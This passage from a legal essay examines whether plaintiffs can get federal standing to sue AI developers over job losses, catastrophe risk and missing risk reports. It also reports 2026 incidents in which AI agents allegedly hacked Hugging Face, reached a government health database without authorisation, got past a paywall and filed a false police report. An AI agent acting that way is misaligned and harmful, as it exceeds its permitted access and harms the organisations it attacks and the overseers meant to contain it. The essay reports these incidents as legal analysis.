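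The strength of this objection depends on the harm. An order against OpenAI may do little to prevent job losses, because a competitor's model can replace the same workers. But an order that keeps OpenAI's own agents contained prevents an attack by those agents, whatever Google does. Hunt's proposed conditions were also a poor match for his injuries, because more safety research at OpenAI would not save a paralegal's job in Honolulu.

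Suing several developers together would partly answer the objection. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court in November 2026, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An order against all five would still not cover foreign developers or models that anyone can already download.

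### After the dismissal

The judge gave Hunt until 8 October 2025 to fix his complaint but barred him from adding defendants or claims without permission. Hunt filed a new version and again asked for an injunction. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that on 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), the company repeated that possible future harms are not an injury and that an order against it alone would not remedy them. There are no later public reports of the case.

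Hunt's suit might have failed even with a better account of his injury, because OpenAI had also invoked the political question doctrine, under which federal courts leave some disputes to Congress and the president. MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes the company's view that Hunt was raising "general policy grievances". The judge did not decide whether the doctrine applied, so the argument can still be raised against the next plaintiff.

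*Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024) is the other early example. It was a proposed class action in California over personal data that OpenAI had used to train its models, but the complaint also discussed AI's risks to humanity at length. The judge accepted that AI may raise "grave concerns for society" but reminded the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting", a passage that the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii later quoted. The judge did not analyze injury, causation and redress in that passage, so it is weaker authority on standing than *Hunt*. People whose data a company has taken have at least the beginnings of a personal claim, but the passage suggests that lengthy warnings about humanity make that claim harder for a judge to find.

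### Plaintiffs who might pass

A plaintiff needs standing for each remedy, as the Supreme Court repeated in *TransUnion*, so the injury also limits what the court can order.

A trademark dispute shows how a court can find an injury imminent before a product is on sale. The company iyO sued OpenAI and its device business, IO Products, over the name "io". OpenAI argued that a ban on the name was premature because there was no evidence that it would sell a product called "io". Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Skeptical About OpenAI's Bid to Undo 'io' Ban* (2025) reports that one appeal judge pointed to a promotional video that mentioned a big product in the works. The court upheld the temporary ban in December 2025 and found the alleged infringement "sufficiently imminent", according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025). A developer's own announcement can therefore help prove that an injury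 is near. But in a trademark case the use of a confusing name is itself the injury, whereas releasing a dangerous model is only the first step towards one. The order also covered only the name and did not stop OpenAI from developing the device.

A woman sued OpenAI as Jane Doe in a California state court on 9 April 2026. She did not have to satisfy Article III there, but her evidence that she was already under threat is the kind a federal court would want. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (Doe, 2026) alleged that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write dozens of fake psychological reports about her. He also left voicemails threatening her safety and sent her family an encoded death threat. OpenAI had banned his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", but restored it after an appeal. In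 April a criminal court ordered his release from custody because of a procedural failure by the state.

Doe asked the court to keep her alleged stalker off ChatGPT. She also wanted OpenAI to warn her if he tried to return, alert other potential victims, and give her his chat logs. Four days after she sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was easy to grant because OpenAI had already agreed to suspend the account. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) raises the objection that the man was not a party and could not defend his right to free speech.

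A plaintiff like Doe could seek an order about the user who threatens her and perhaps about the safeguards that failed to stop him. She could not use that threat to block everyone else's access to ChatGPT, and it would give her no obvious basis for delaying a new model that he has never used.

A company that AI agents have attacked, such as Hugging Face, would have little trouble showing a past injury. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents that lasted about two and a half days. Causation is simpler than when a criminal misuses a chatbot, because no independent human attacker came between the developer and the damage. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs list other possible claimants, including the University of New Mexico and the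 Philadelphia police. Agents allegedly tried to hack the university's digital library, and one allegedly sent the police a false report.

A past attack supports a claim for damages, but an injunction requires a real prospect of another. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused an injunction to a man choked by police, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. Hugging Face would need evidence that OpenAI still runs similar tests without adequate containment and that its own systems remain a likely target. Evidence of other incidents would help. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, called it one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab". That reply would do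 little to rebut Hugging Face on redress, because better containment at OpenAI would still protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents.

The company could ask for isolated test environments, continuous monitoring and prompt warning of an escape. It would struggle to justify a ban on public releases, since the agents that attacked it were running on experimental models inside OpenAI.

Suppose an insurer tells a claims handler in writing that a named developer's model will replace her team on 1 March. She has the concrete, imminent injury that Hunt lacked. The insurer decides to dismiss her, but *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* allows causation through a third party whose reaction is predictable, and the written notice is good evidence of that. Redress is harder to prove. If a court kept the model off the market, the insurer might buy a rival's, so she would need to show that no other product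 could do the work.

She would do better to sue the insurer, although she would still need a legal right to enforce. Federal law entitles many workers to 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but the remedy for missing notice is back pay, and the law does not let a court stop the layoff. If her union's contract restricts automation, she or the union might be able to delay the change at her own workplace. The contract would not let her stop the developer from selling the model to others.

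## How likely and how near the harm must be

A claims handler who knows the date software will replace her can tell a judge what her injury will be and when. Most people who fear a new model can only point to a chance of injury, and the Supreme Court has used two formulas for how large that chance must be.

### "Certainly impending" and "substantial risk"

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers challenged a law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They expected the government to intercept their calls with clients and sources. Five of the nine justices held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' depended on too many uncertain steps. The government would have to target one of the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another surveillance power,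 get approval from a special court, succeed in the interception, and catch a conversation with a plaintiff.

A nonprofit that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks would have to prove a similar chain of events. A criminal would have to get access to the new model, choose it over existing models, get past its safeguards, carry out a successful attack and hit one of the nonprofit's members. Even if each step had an 80% chance of following the last, the chance of all five would be only about 33%. At 50% a step, it would be about 3%. The criminal's choice of this model over others may be the hardest step to prove. The *Clapper* majority held that doubt about which surveillance power the government would use was enough by itself to stop the plaintiffs from tracing their injury to the law. A developer could similarly argue that a criminal who cannot get its model will use a rival's.

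Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, thought the interceptions were very likely. The government had already intercepted about 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving one plaintiff's client. He asked whether a court would turn away homeowners threatened by an unlawful dam because the risk of a flood was only 60%, not 90%. The majority conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but found that the plaintiffs had not met even that standard.

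The footnote became more important a year later in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group challenged an Ohio law against false campaign statements before anyone had prosecuted the group over the statements it planned to make. All nine justices let the case go ahead, writing that a future injury may suffice if it is certainly impending or there is a substantial risk of it. Marty Lederman, a law professor, pointed out in SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014) that any injury that is certainly impending is also a substantial risk, so in practice a plaintiff needs to prove only the risk. He also warned that the Court had tied its ruling to the circumstances of the case and might demand more where free speech is not at stake.

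Neither formula sets a percentage, but *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) shows what kind of evidence can be enough. Farmers of ordinary alfalfa feared that bees would carry pollen from a genetically engineered variety to their crops. They could show that growers were already planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-producing areas and that the bees fly at least two to ten miles. They would also have to pay for tests whether or not any pollen arrived, and the Court counted that cost as an injury. It did not count the *Clapper* plaintiffs' precautions as an injury because the danger was too speculative. A service such as RubyGems, which Florida says OpenAI's agents have attacked, may be the possible AI plaintiff most like the alfalfa farmers if it now has to pay for extra checks.

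A claim can fail because the harm is too far in the future, even if it is likely. In *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003), a senator challenged campaign rules that would not affect him until he ran again in 2008, and the Court found the injury too remote in time. A nonprofit can tell the judge that a model will be released in 60 days, but the release itself is not the injury. The harm may still be too remote if it depends on what people do with the model over several years.

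### Why a risk supports an injunction better than damages

The credit agency TransUnion wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. Another 6,332 had the same false alert in their files but could not show that the agency had sent it to anyone. They argued that it might have done so at any moment. The Court rejected this argument, comparing them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue if he crashes into her, but not if she arrives safely.

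The Court treated injunctions differently. A person at risk may ask a court to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". This helps an outsider who wants to delay a release, since the delay would be meant to prevent future harm, but the outsider must still show that level of risk.

The justices left open whether distress at knowing about a danger could itself be an injury. Someone distressed by the risks of a new model could try that argument, but *Clapper* weighs against it, because the Court held there that a subjective fear of surveillance was not enough for standing.

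### Courts that counted the victims

Large organisations have argued that a small risk to each member makes harm to at least one of them nearly certain. The argument succeeded in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that reviews many regulations. An EPA rule had let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. The environmental group's expert expected the rule to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers.

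The Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* records that the court dismissed the case in March 2006 because it found the claim too speculative. The court changed its mind in August, largely because it had first considered the risk per year, which seemed trivial, and the EPA's own expert then told the judges that a lifetime was the more appropriate period. Over a lifetime, a person's chance of getting a nonfatal skin cancer from the rule was about 1 in 200,000 by the industry's figures and 1 in 129,000 by the EPA's. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would get the disease. The judges found this sufficient, though they expressed no opinion on whether courts should count harm this way. The group then lost on the merits.

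The same court was much less receptive a year later. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, wanted a stricter rule on the dashboard lights that warn drivers about underinflated tyres. It argued that the weaker rule would lead to several hundred extra injuries a year in the United States, including some to its members. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that combining 130,000 remote claims did not help the group, because each claim was still remote. He also rejected the idea that the risk itself is the injury, partly because everyone receives "the same dose of risk", so the risk is not personal to anyone. Kavanaugh has since joined the Supreme Court, where he wrote the opinions in *TransUnion* and *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*.

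The 2007 opinion still allowed some suits over increased risk. A plaintiff must show that the challenged act substantially increases the risk and that the total risk, including the increase, is substantial. Public Citizen then submitted a statistician's estimate that the added lifetime risk of death was between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000, roughly 2 to 17 times the risk of treatable cancer that had sufficed in 2006. The group still lost, in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), because the judges found the calculation unreliable. The statistician had included tyres that failed because of manufacturing defects. He had also counted the cars in which the group's preferred standard would give an earlier warning but ignored the 39% in which the warning would come later. The judges added that if they had been free to follow only the Supreme Court's precedents,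 they would not have let the group submit statistics.

The Supreme Court then rejected the method for organisations in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), by five votes to four. Environmental groups with some 700,000 members had challenged a rule that exempted small timber sales in national forests from public comment. Justice Breyer thought it realistic to expect that some of those members would visit an affected forest. The ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor* quotes Justice Antonin Scalia calling this "a hitherto unheard-of test for organizational standing". A group has to name a member who will be hurt, unless the challenged act affects all of its members.

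It is uncertain whether the skin cancer decision survives *Summers*. A group can find out which of its members visit a forest by asking them where they hike, but nobody can name the people who will get cancer from a thinner ozone layer. In his paper *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, Mank (2011) examined the question and acknowledged that his interpretation had changed since an article he published a year earlier.

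### The same sum for an AI model

The arithmetic seems to favour a nonprofit with 1,000,000 members. If a release gave each member a 1 in 200,000 chance of serious injury, the expected number of victims would be five, more than in the skin cancer case. If the injuries were independent, the chance of at least one would be above 99%.

A nonprofit challenging an AI deployment would have trouble producing a figure like the 1 in 200,000 in the skin cancer case. Both sides in that case relied on a model that the EPA's expert had built, and they disagreed only about details. No regulator has built such a model for frontier AI, and no estimate is generally accepted. The developer also holds most of the evidence that an estimate would need. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers largely have a monopoly on information about how their systems work,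 and that they have a reason to stay ignorant of the harm, because a company can be liable for dangers it knew about. After *Public Citizen*, a nonprofit that offered a rough guess could expect the developer's statisticians to point out its flaws.

The other difficulty is that a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic could hit nearly everyone at once. Skin cancers occur one by one, so a small risk spread over many people produces a fairly predictable number of victims. In the extreme case of a pandemic that makes either every member a victim or none, a 1 in 200,000 risk to a million members still gives an expected five victims, but there is a 99.9995% chance of none. The nonprofit could then not show that some of its members would probably be hurt, however many it recruited.

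Correlation also removes two of the courts' objections. Kavanaugh had complained that no one could say which few hundred of 300 million Americans the tyre rule would injure, and Scalia wanted the group to name a member who would be harmed. If the harm would reach every member, the group can name any of them. The outcome then depends on the probability of the catastrophe. At 5%, each member would face a risk 10,000 times as large as the one that sufficed in the skin cancer case, and a court would find it hard to call that trivial. If the probability were one in a billion, a larger membership would not help, because adding members would not raise the chance that at least one of them is harmed.

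### The black hole case

The closest precedent for a feared catastrophe is *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, from starting up. They feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole, or an exotic form of matter, that would consume the Earth. They argued that the United States, which had helped pay for the collider, had not studied its environmental effects as NEPA requires.

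The judge dismissed the case on 26 September 2008, 16 days after the first beam went round the collider. She held that NEPA did not apply because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the machine. She did not rule on the physics. Wagner appealed, and in August 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that he lacked standing because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. It added that the US government's failure to write a report would not cause the "destruction of the earth", since a European organisation had built and ran the collider.

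That second reason would not protect an American developer that runs its own model, but the first would unless the challenger had better evidence than Wagner. The challenger would have one advantage, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, and AI developers have no equally long record to cite. But Wagner could describe a physical mechanism and a particular machine, whereas many AI scenarios don't specify which model would do the damage or how.

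In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson suggested that a judge who cannot follow the physics in such a dispute should examine the people and institutions behind the safety assurances. The judge can find out whether the assessors have a stake in the project, have made mistakes before, or are still changing their theory. Johnson noted that physicists had changed their reasons for calling the collider safe. They first thought it could not make black holes, then relied on a prediction that any black holes would evaporate, and later turned to evidence from cosmic rays and dense stars.

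This matters because an expert's argument can be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the mathematics in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its reasoning is flawed. If the chance of disaster given flawed reasoning is also 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

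Judges are used to deciding whether a witness is biased or careless, so they could use Johnson's method on AI developers. They could check who paid for a safety evaluation, how much time the testers had and whether staff objected. However, such evidence mainly shows that a developer's assurances are unreliable, and the plaintiff would still have to prove that harm is likely.

### Weighing the probability by the size of the harm

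Both Supreme Court formulas consider how likely an injury is, but not how large. Jonathan Nash, another law professor, argued in *Standing and the Precautionary Principle* (2008) that courts should hear plaintiffs who face an uncertain but catastrophic and irreversible harm. In *Standing's Expected Value* (2013), he proposed that judges multiply the probability of an injury by its magnitude. By that measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a $500,000 house equals a certain loss of $50, which federal courts often accept as an injury. Andrew Hessick went further in *Probabilistic Standing* (2012), arguing that Article III sets no minimum probability, so even a small risk can be enough.

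In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a case about forest fires, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in its probability needed to establish standing.

Judge Kavanaugh objected in *Public Citizen* that almost every government decision slightly changes somebody's risk, so "virtually any citizen" could challenge virtually any decision. Considering the size of the harm makes this problem worse, because a plaintiff who alleges human extinction can multiply it by a tiny probability and still get a large expected harm. A patient with an incurable disease could use the same calculation to argue against delaying a new model, since any delay carries some chance of delaying a cure.

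Supporters can reply that a plaintiff with standing still needs a legal duty and a cause of action. This reply is stronger for suits against AI developers than for suits against agencies, because few laws limit what a developer may release, while anyone with standing can challenge a great many agency decisions. But it doesn't supply the missing probability estimate, and without one a judge can't calculate the expected harm, however large the possible harm is. *Clapper* and *Summers* also bind lower courts, so a challenger can't count on either proposal until the Supreme Court changes its approach.

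### What the 2026 incidents and the developers' warnings add

Courts have so far expected plaintiffs to show what an AI product does. In the Raw Story case, the publishers wanted an injunction because earlier versions of ChatGPT had produced plagiarised text. The judge found no substantial risk that the current version would reproduce their work. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* explains that ChatGPT had trained on so much material that it was unlikely to copy from any of the publishers' articles, although they had published more than 400,000. In *Thele*, the Gmail case about what Gemini "could have" accessed, the judge refused an injunction for the further reason that users could end any future risk by switching the feature off, according to Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in such cases. That reasoning would not apply to someone at risk from other people's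 use of a model, or from agents that act on their own.

The agent incidents of 2026 give challengers stronger grounds than a claim that harm could occur. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of events in which models acted without human intervention. In one, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. In another, an agent got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. These events shorten the chain of guesses that defeated the *Clapper* plaintiffs, because challengers don't have to predict that a criminal will obtain the model and misuse it.

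Past incidents help some plaintiffs much more than others. An organisation that runs the kind of database that agents have repeatedly attacked can argue that another attack is a substantial risk. For an ordinary member of a nonprofit, even several thousand incidents across all the world's computer systems may amount to only a small chance of personal loss. A breached paywall shows that developers' controls fail, which makes fears of a pandemic or human extinction more plausible, but it doesn't establish how probable either is.

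Developers have sometimes estimated the probability of harm themselves. The complaint cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". A plaintiff can normally use a company's own statements as evidence against it, so it would be awkward for Anthropic to argue that the danger is imaginary. But the estimate is much weaker evidence against Google or Meta, and it comes from an interview rather than a calculation that a statistician could check.

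The estimate also covers AI as a whole, not the particular conduct a lawsuit would challenge. A 25% total risk would be substantial under the D.C. Circuit's test, but the challenger would still have to show how much one release adds. An increase of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, would be 20 times the risk in the skin cancer case. Nobody has shown that a given release adds that much, and a developer could reply that its model reduces the danger by helping defenders or by displacing a less careful rival's model.

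Other warnings in the complaint give no probability. A Google DeepMind paper describes human-level AI as plausible by 2030 and as something that could "permanently destroy humanity", but the word "could" also weakened Hunt's complaint in Hawaii. Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe concerns the size of the loss, so it would strengthen a case under Nash's proposal. It would not help under *Clapper*, because it does not show that the loss is any more likely or any nearer.

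## Rights to procedure and information that a statute can create

Someone who cannot prove that a model will probably hurt them may still be able to prove that its developer or a government agency skipped a step that a statute requires. Federal courts sometimes require less of such a plaintiff. Congress has not yet given outsiders such a right over the release of a frontier model, so the existing cases are mainly useful for judging what a future statute could achieve.

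### The neighbour of the dam

A procedural right entitles someone to have officials or companies follow a set process, such as publishing an assessment before they act. The U.S. Supreme Court described how such a right affects standing in footnote 7 of *Lujan*, using the example of a federal agency that is about to license a dam without preparing the environmental study that the law requires. Someone who lives next to the site can sue over the missing study without showing that it would lead the agency to refuse or change the licence, even if the dam will take many years to finish.

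The footnote relaxes two parts of the standing test. For redressability, the neighbour must show only a chance, not a likelihood, that a ruling would prevent the injury. For immediacy, the flooding can be years away. Without these exceptions, hardly anyone could enforce a duty to carry out a study, because nobody can prove what an unwritten study would have concluded.

The neighbour must still have a concrete personal interest, in this case a home that the water might reach. People at the other end of the country have no such interest and cannot sue. Defenders of Wildlife tried to avoid this requirement by relying on a clause in the Endangered Species Act that lets "any person" sue over a violation. An appeals court agreed that the clause gave everyone a right to have agencies consult the wildlife officials. Six justices disagreed, holding that Congress cannot turn an interest in seeing the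 government obey the law into a personal injury by calling it a right.

The plaintiff must also connect the project to the threatened interest. In *Florida Audubon Society v. Bentsen* (1996), environmental groups challenged a tax credit for an ethanol-based fuel additive because the government had approved the credit without an environmental study. They argued that the credit would lead farmers to plant more crops for ethanol and damage wildlife areas that the groups' members visited. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the groups could not trace the credit to damage in any particular area. A nonprofit suing over a missing risk report would likewise have to connect the release to a danger to one of its members, though it would not have to prove that the report would have stopped the release.

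### When only the procedure is left

The environmental groups in *Summers* first relied on Ara Marderosian, who had repeatedly visited Burnt Ridge and had definite plans to return. The Forest Service planned to sell timber from 238 acres of burnt forest there without inviting public comment. The government conceded that he had standing to challenge the sale, even though his comments might not have changed it. The parties then settled the Burnt Ridge dispute, and the groups continued to challenge the rule that had exempted such sales from comment.

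The plaintiffs' remaining injury was the loss of a chance to comment on other sales. The majority held that a procedural right "in vacuo", meaning one with no concrete interest behind it, does not give anyone standing. Congress can loosen the redressability requirement, but it cannot remove the requirement of injury in fact, which the majority called "a hard floor".

This creates a problem for anyone who wants to change a developer's general practice. A nonprofit might sue over one release on behalf of a member whom it endangers, and also challenge the developer's practice of releasing models without reports. If the developer settles the claim over that release, the rest of the case may fail. Mank suggests that *Summers* may also have narrowed the exception to the immediacy requirement when a group cannot specify when and where the next violation will affect its members.

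### How a statute helped Massachusetts and its absence hurt Hunt

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court applied the dam footnote to climate change. Massachusetts and others had challenged the agency's refusal to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. One appeals judge thought none of them had standing, because global warming was "harmful to humanity at large" and they could not show particular injuries to themselves. People who fear a catastrophe from AI often face the same objection.

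Five justices let Massachusetts sue. The Clean Air Act gave the state a right to challenge the agency's refusal to regulate, and the majority called that authorisation "of critical importance". A litigant with such a right needs to show only "some possibility" that a ruling will make the party causing the injury reconsider, so Massachusetts did not have to prove that the agency would regulate. It also had a concrete interest, because rising seas threatened coastal land it owned.

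A private group cannot count on equally generous treatment, because the majority also gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" as a state. But the ruling may also have expanded the kinds of procedural right that qualify for the relaxed standing test in the dam footnote. *Reconciling Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, a student note in a Columbia law journal, argues that it did and that federal courts have neglected the change. The dam's neighbour has a right to a step in the agency's decision, whereas Massachusetts had a right to have a court review the decision itself. If the note is correct, Congress could let outsiders petition an agency to act on a dangerous model and then challenge a refusal under the relaxed test.

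The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found *Massachusetts* "easily distinguishable" from Hunt's suit against OpenAI because Hunt was not asserting a statutory procedural right. His claims came from state law, so he had to meet the normal standard for redressability. A procedural right would have helped him only with redressability, because it would not have supplied the concrete and imminent injury he also lacked.

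### When missing information is the injury

A statute can also entitle people to information, and a refusal to provide it can count as an injury. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), two advocacy groups sought the names of potential judicial nominees whom the department had asked an American Bar Association committee to vet. They relied on a statute that opens the records of federal advisory committees to the public. The Supreme Court held that the refusal gave them standing, even though anyone else could have made the same request. They lost the case because the statute did not cover the committee.

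In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters complained that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, had spent enough on elections to count as a "political committee", which would have obliged it to report donors who gave more than $200 a year. The commission, which enforces campaign finance law, disagreed and dismissed the complaint. Six justices held that the voters had standing because the missing information would have helped them evaluate candidates. Millions of other voters lacked the same information, but a widely shared injury can be enough for standing if it is concrete.

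The voters had sued the commission, not AIPAC. The statute allowed anyone to complain to the commission and allowed a party "aggrieved" by the dismissal of its complaint to go to court. A similar clause in an AI statute would help outsiders whose complaints a regulator had dismissed, since they usually have no further recourse at present. The clause would not guarantee disclosure. The Court sent the AIPAC dispute back to the commission, which had since changed its rules on membership organisations and might have excused AIPAC under them.

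*Informational Standing* (Sunstein, 1999) connects lawsuits over missing information with the rise of laws that require disclosure instead of dictating how companies operate. California's SB 53 largely follows that approach, so the law on missing information may matter more for AI than the law on procedural rights.

The Supreme Court has since become stricter. Some of the plaintiffs in *TransUnion* complained that the agency had sent them information about their credit files in the wrong format. Apart from the lead plaintiff, none had shown that they opened the letters. The Court rejected their claims because they had identified no "downstream consequences", such as a mistake they could have corrected sooner. It distinguished *Akins* and *Public Citizen*, partly because those cases involved laws that entitle the whole public to information.

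That distinction leaves it unclear how much someone who wants a public risk report would have to prove. The Court could have clarified the law on missing information in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023). The plaintiff had sued hundreds of hotels for leaving accessibility information off their booking pages, although she did not plan to stay in them. The Court held that the case was moot and did not decide whether she had standing.

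Standing to sue over a missing disclosure also depends on whom the disclosure was meant to protect. In 2017 EPIC sued a presidential commission that was collecting voters' data without having published a privacy impact assessment. The D.C. Circuit held that EPIC lacked standing, because Congress had required these assessments to protect the people whose data the government collects, and EPIC was not a voter. A nonprofit that sued over an unpublished AI report could lose for the same reason if Congress had required the report only to protect the model's users.

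### A hospital and an unpublished risk report

Suppose a federal statute requires developers to publish a risk report, including known error rates, at least 30 days before they release a model, and lets anyone who is denied the report sue. A hospital uses a model to search patients' notes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer will replace that model with a new version on 1 June and retire the old one. It should have published its report by 2 May but has not.

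The hospital has a strong informational claim. It needs the error rates to decide whether to keep using the product, and without them it must spend $150,000 on its own tests. The developer could argue that the hospital chose to spend that money, as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had chosen to take precautions. The hospital could reply that it cannot responsibly use an untested system for sepsis alerts, so its costs are more like those of the alfalfa farmers who had to test their crops. Its case would be weaker if the developer kept the old version available, because the hospital could then avoid the risk by declining the update.

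The natural remedy is an order to publish the report. If the developer publishes an accurate but alarming report on 20 May, the informational injury ends and the release may still go ahead on 1 June. To delay the release, the hospital would need a statute that makes publication a condition of release. A judge could then delay it until 19 June, 30 days after publication, but could not keep the model off the market because of what the report revealed.

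The hospital could also claim a procedural injury based on its interest in treating patients safely. It would have to show that the new version threatens its work, for example because earlier updates had missed cases of sepsis, but not that writing the report would have led the developer to fix the model. It is less certain that a court would apply this relaxed test, since *Lujan* and *Massachusetts* were suits against government agencies and this defendant is a private company.

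A nonprofit with 1,000,000 members, none of whom relies on the model, would have only the informational claim. *Public Citizen* is its best precedent, because the groups in that case wanted the information to take part in a public debate about judges. The nonprofit's position would improve if the statute also let the public comment before release, since its members could then show what the missing report had prevented them from doing.

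Under a statute like SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce, the hospital would have an injury but no cause of action.

### How far Congress may go

Antonin Scalia argued for strict limits on standing in a 1983 essay, three years before he joined the Supreme Court. He wrote that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities against the majority, which can protect itself through elections. In his view, voters should deal with officials who neglect a law that benefits everyone equally. Vladeck (2016) finds at least some of the essay's core ideas in a long line of later standing decisions, many of which Scalia wrote.

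In *Lujan*, Scalia also argued that if Congress could turn the public's interest in law enforcement into a right that any citizen may take to court, it would transfer the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" to judges. This is a serious objection to letting any critic of AI supervise a regulator through the courts. But elections are a poor remedy when officials have neglected a disclosure law, because voters cannot react to a danger that an unpublished report would have revealed.

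Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting in *Lujan*, feared that the Court was putting new limits on Congress's power to authorise citizen suits. He thought some procedures are so closely tied to preventing a concrete harm that violating them may be enough to show a likelihood of injury. A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release might be one such procedure.

Justice Kennedy agreed that Congress cannot let uninjured people sue, but wrote that it can "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that courts would not otherwise recognise. To do so, it must identify the injury and connect it to the people who may sue. The provision letting "any person" sue did not meet that standard. Congress might meet it by finding that inadequately tested AI agents endanger hospital network operators and giving those operators a right to sue. A judge would then have some reason to accept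 a causal link that might otherwise look speculative.

The majority in *Massachusetts* adopted Kennedy's test. The Center for Progressive Reform therefore criticises *Summers* for trying to "roll the clock back" to Scalia's narrower view without acknowledging the later cases. The criticism has some merit, but Kennedy joined the *Summers* opinion in full. In a short concurrence, he explained that the case would have been different if Congress had tried to provide redress for a concrete injury, and that nothing in the forest statute showed that Congress intended to do so.

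Cass Sunstein rejected the injury-in-fact requirement in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992). He pointed out that English courts had let strangers challenge unlawful official action, and that early American statutes had let informers sue over offences that had not injured them and keep part of the penalty. In his view, Article III requires only that the law give the plaintiff a right to sue. He also thought that courts help ensure faithful execution of the laws when they make officials obey a statute. The informer suits are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the informers stood to gain money and *Lujan* expressly set aside cases in which Congress offers a successful plaintiff a cash bounty.

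*The Court Continues to Confuse Standing* also argues from history but would impose other limits. It argues that the original meaning of Article III required a legal right in a form prescribed by law, a legal question for an independent judge to interpret, and a claim that the plaintiff had not contrived. A nonprofit that opened an account with a developer just to sue would probably fail the last condition.

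The Court's position is now closer to Scalia's than to Sunstein's. In *TransUnion*, five justices held that Congress may give legal protection to harms that already exist in the real world, but may not create an injury by declaring one. They applied this rule to a suit against a private company, a question *Lujan* had left partly open. Justice Thomas dissented. He would let people sue without proof of further harm when a defendant violates a private right that Congress gave them. He would still require more for duties owed to the community as a whole, so his approach might not help someone who sues over a report owed to the public.

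The table applies these views to three possible AI statutes and shows who could sue in federal court.

| What the statute provides | Scalia | Kennedy | Sunstein (1992) | The Court since *TransUnion* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any person may sue over a release without the required report | Only people with a concrete injury | Only people with a concrete injury | Anyone | Only people with a concrete injury |
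| Developers owe the report to the public, and anyone denied it may sue | Probably only people whom the lack of it harms in a distinct way | Probably anyone who needs it for a purpose the statute protects | Anyone denied it | Probably people who can show what they lost without it |
| Congress identifies a danger to organisations that depend on a model and lets them sue | Organisations that prove a concrete threat | Organisations within the group that Congress identified, if the release threatens them | Any organisation the statute covers | Organisations that prove a concrete threat |

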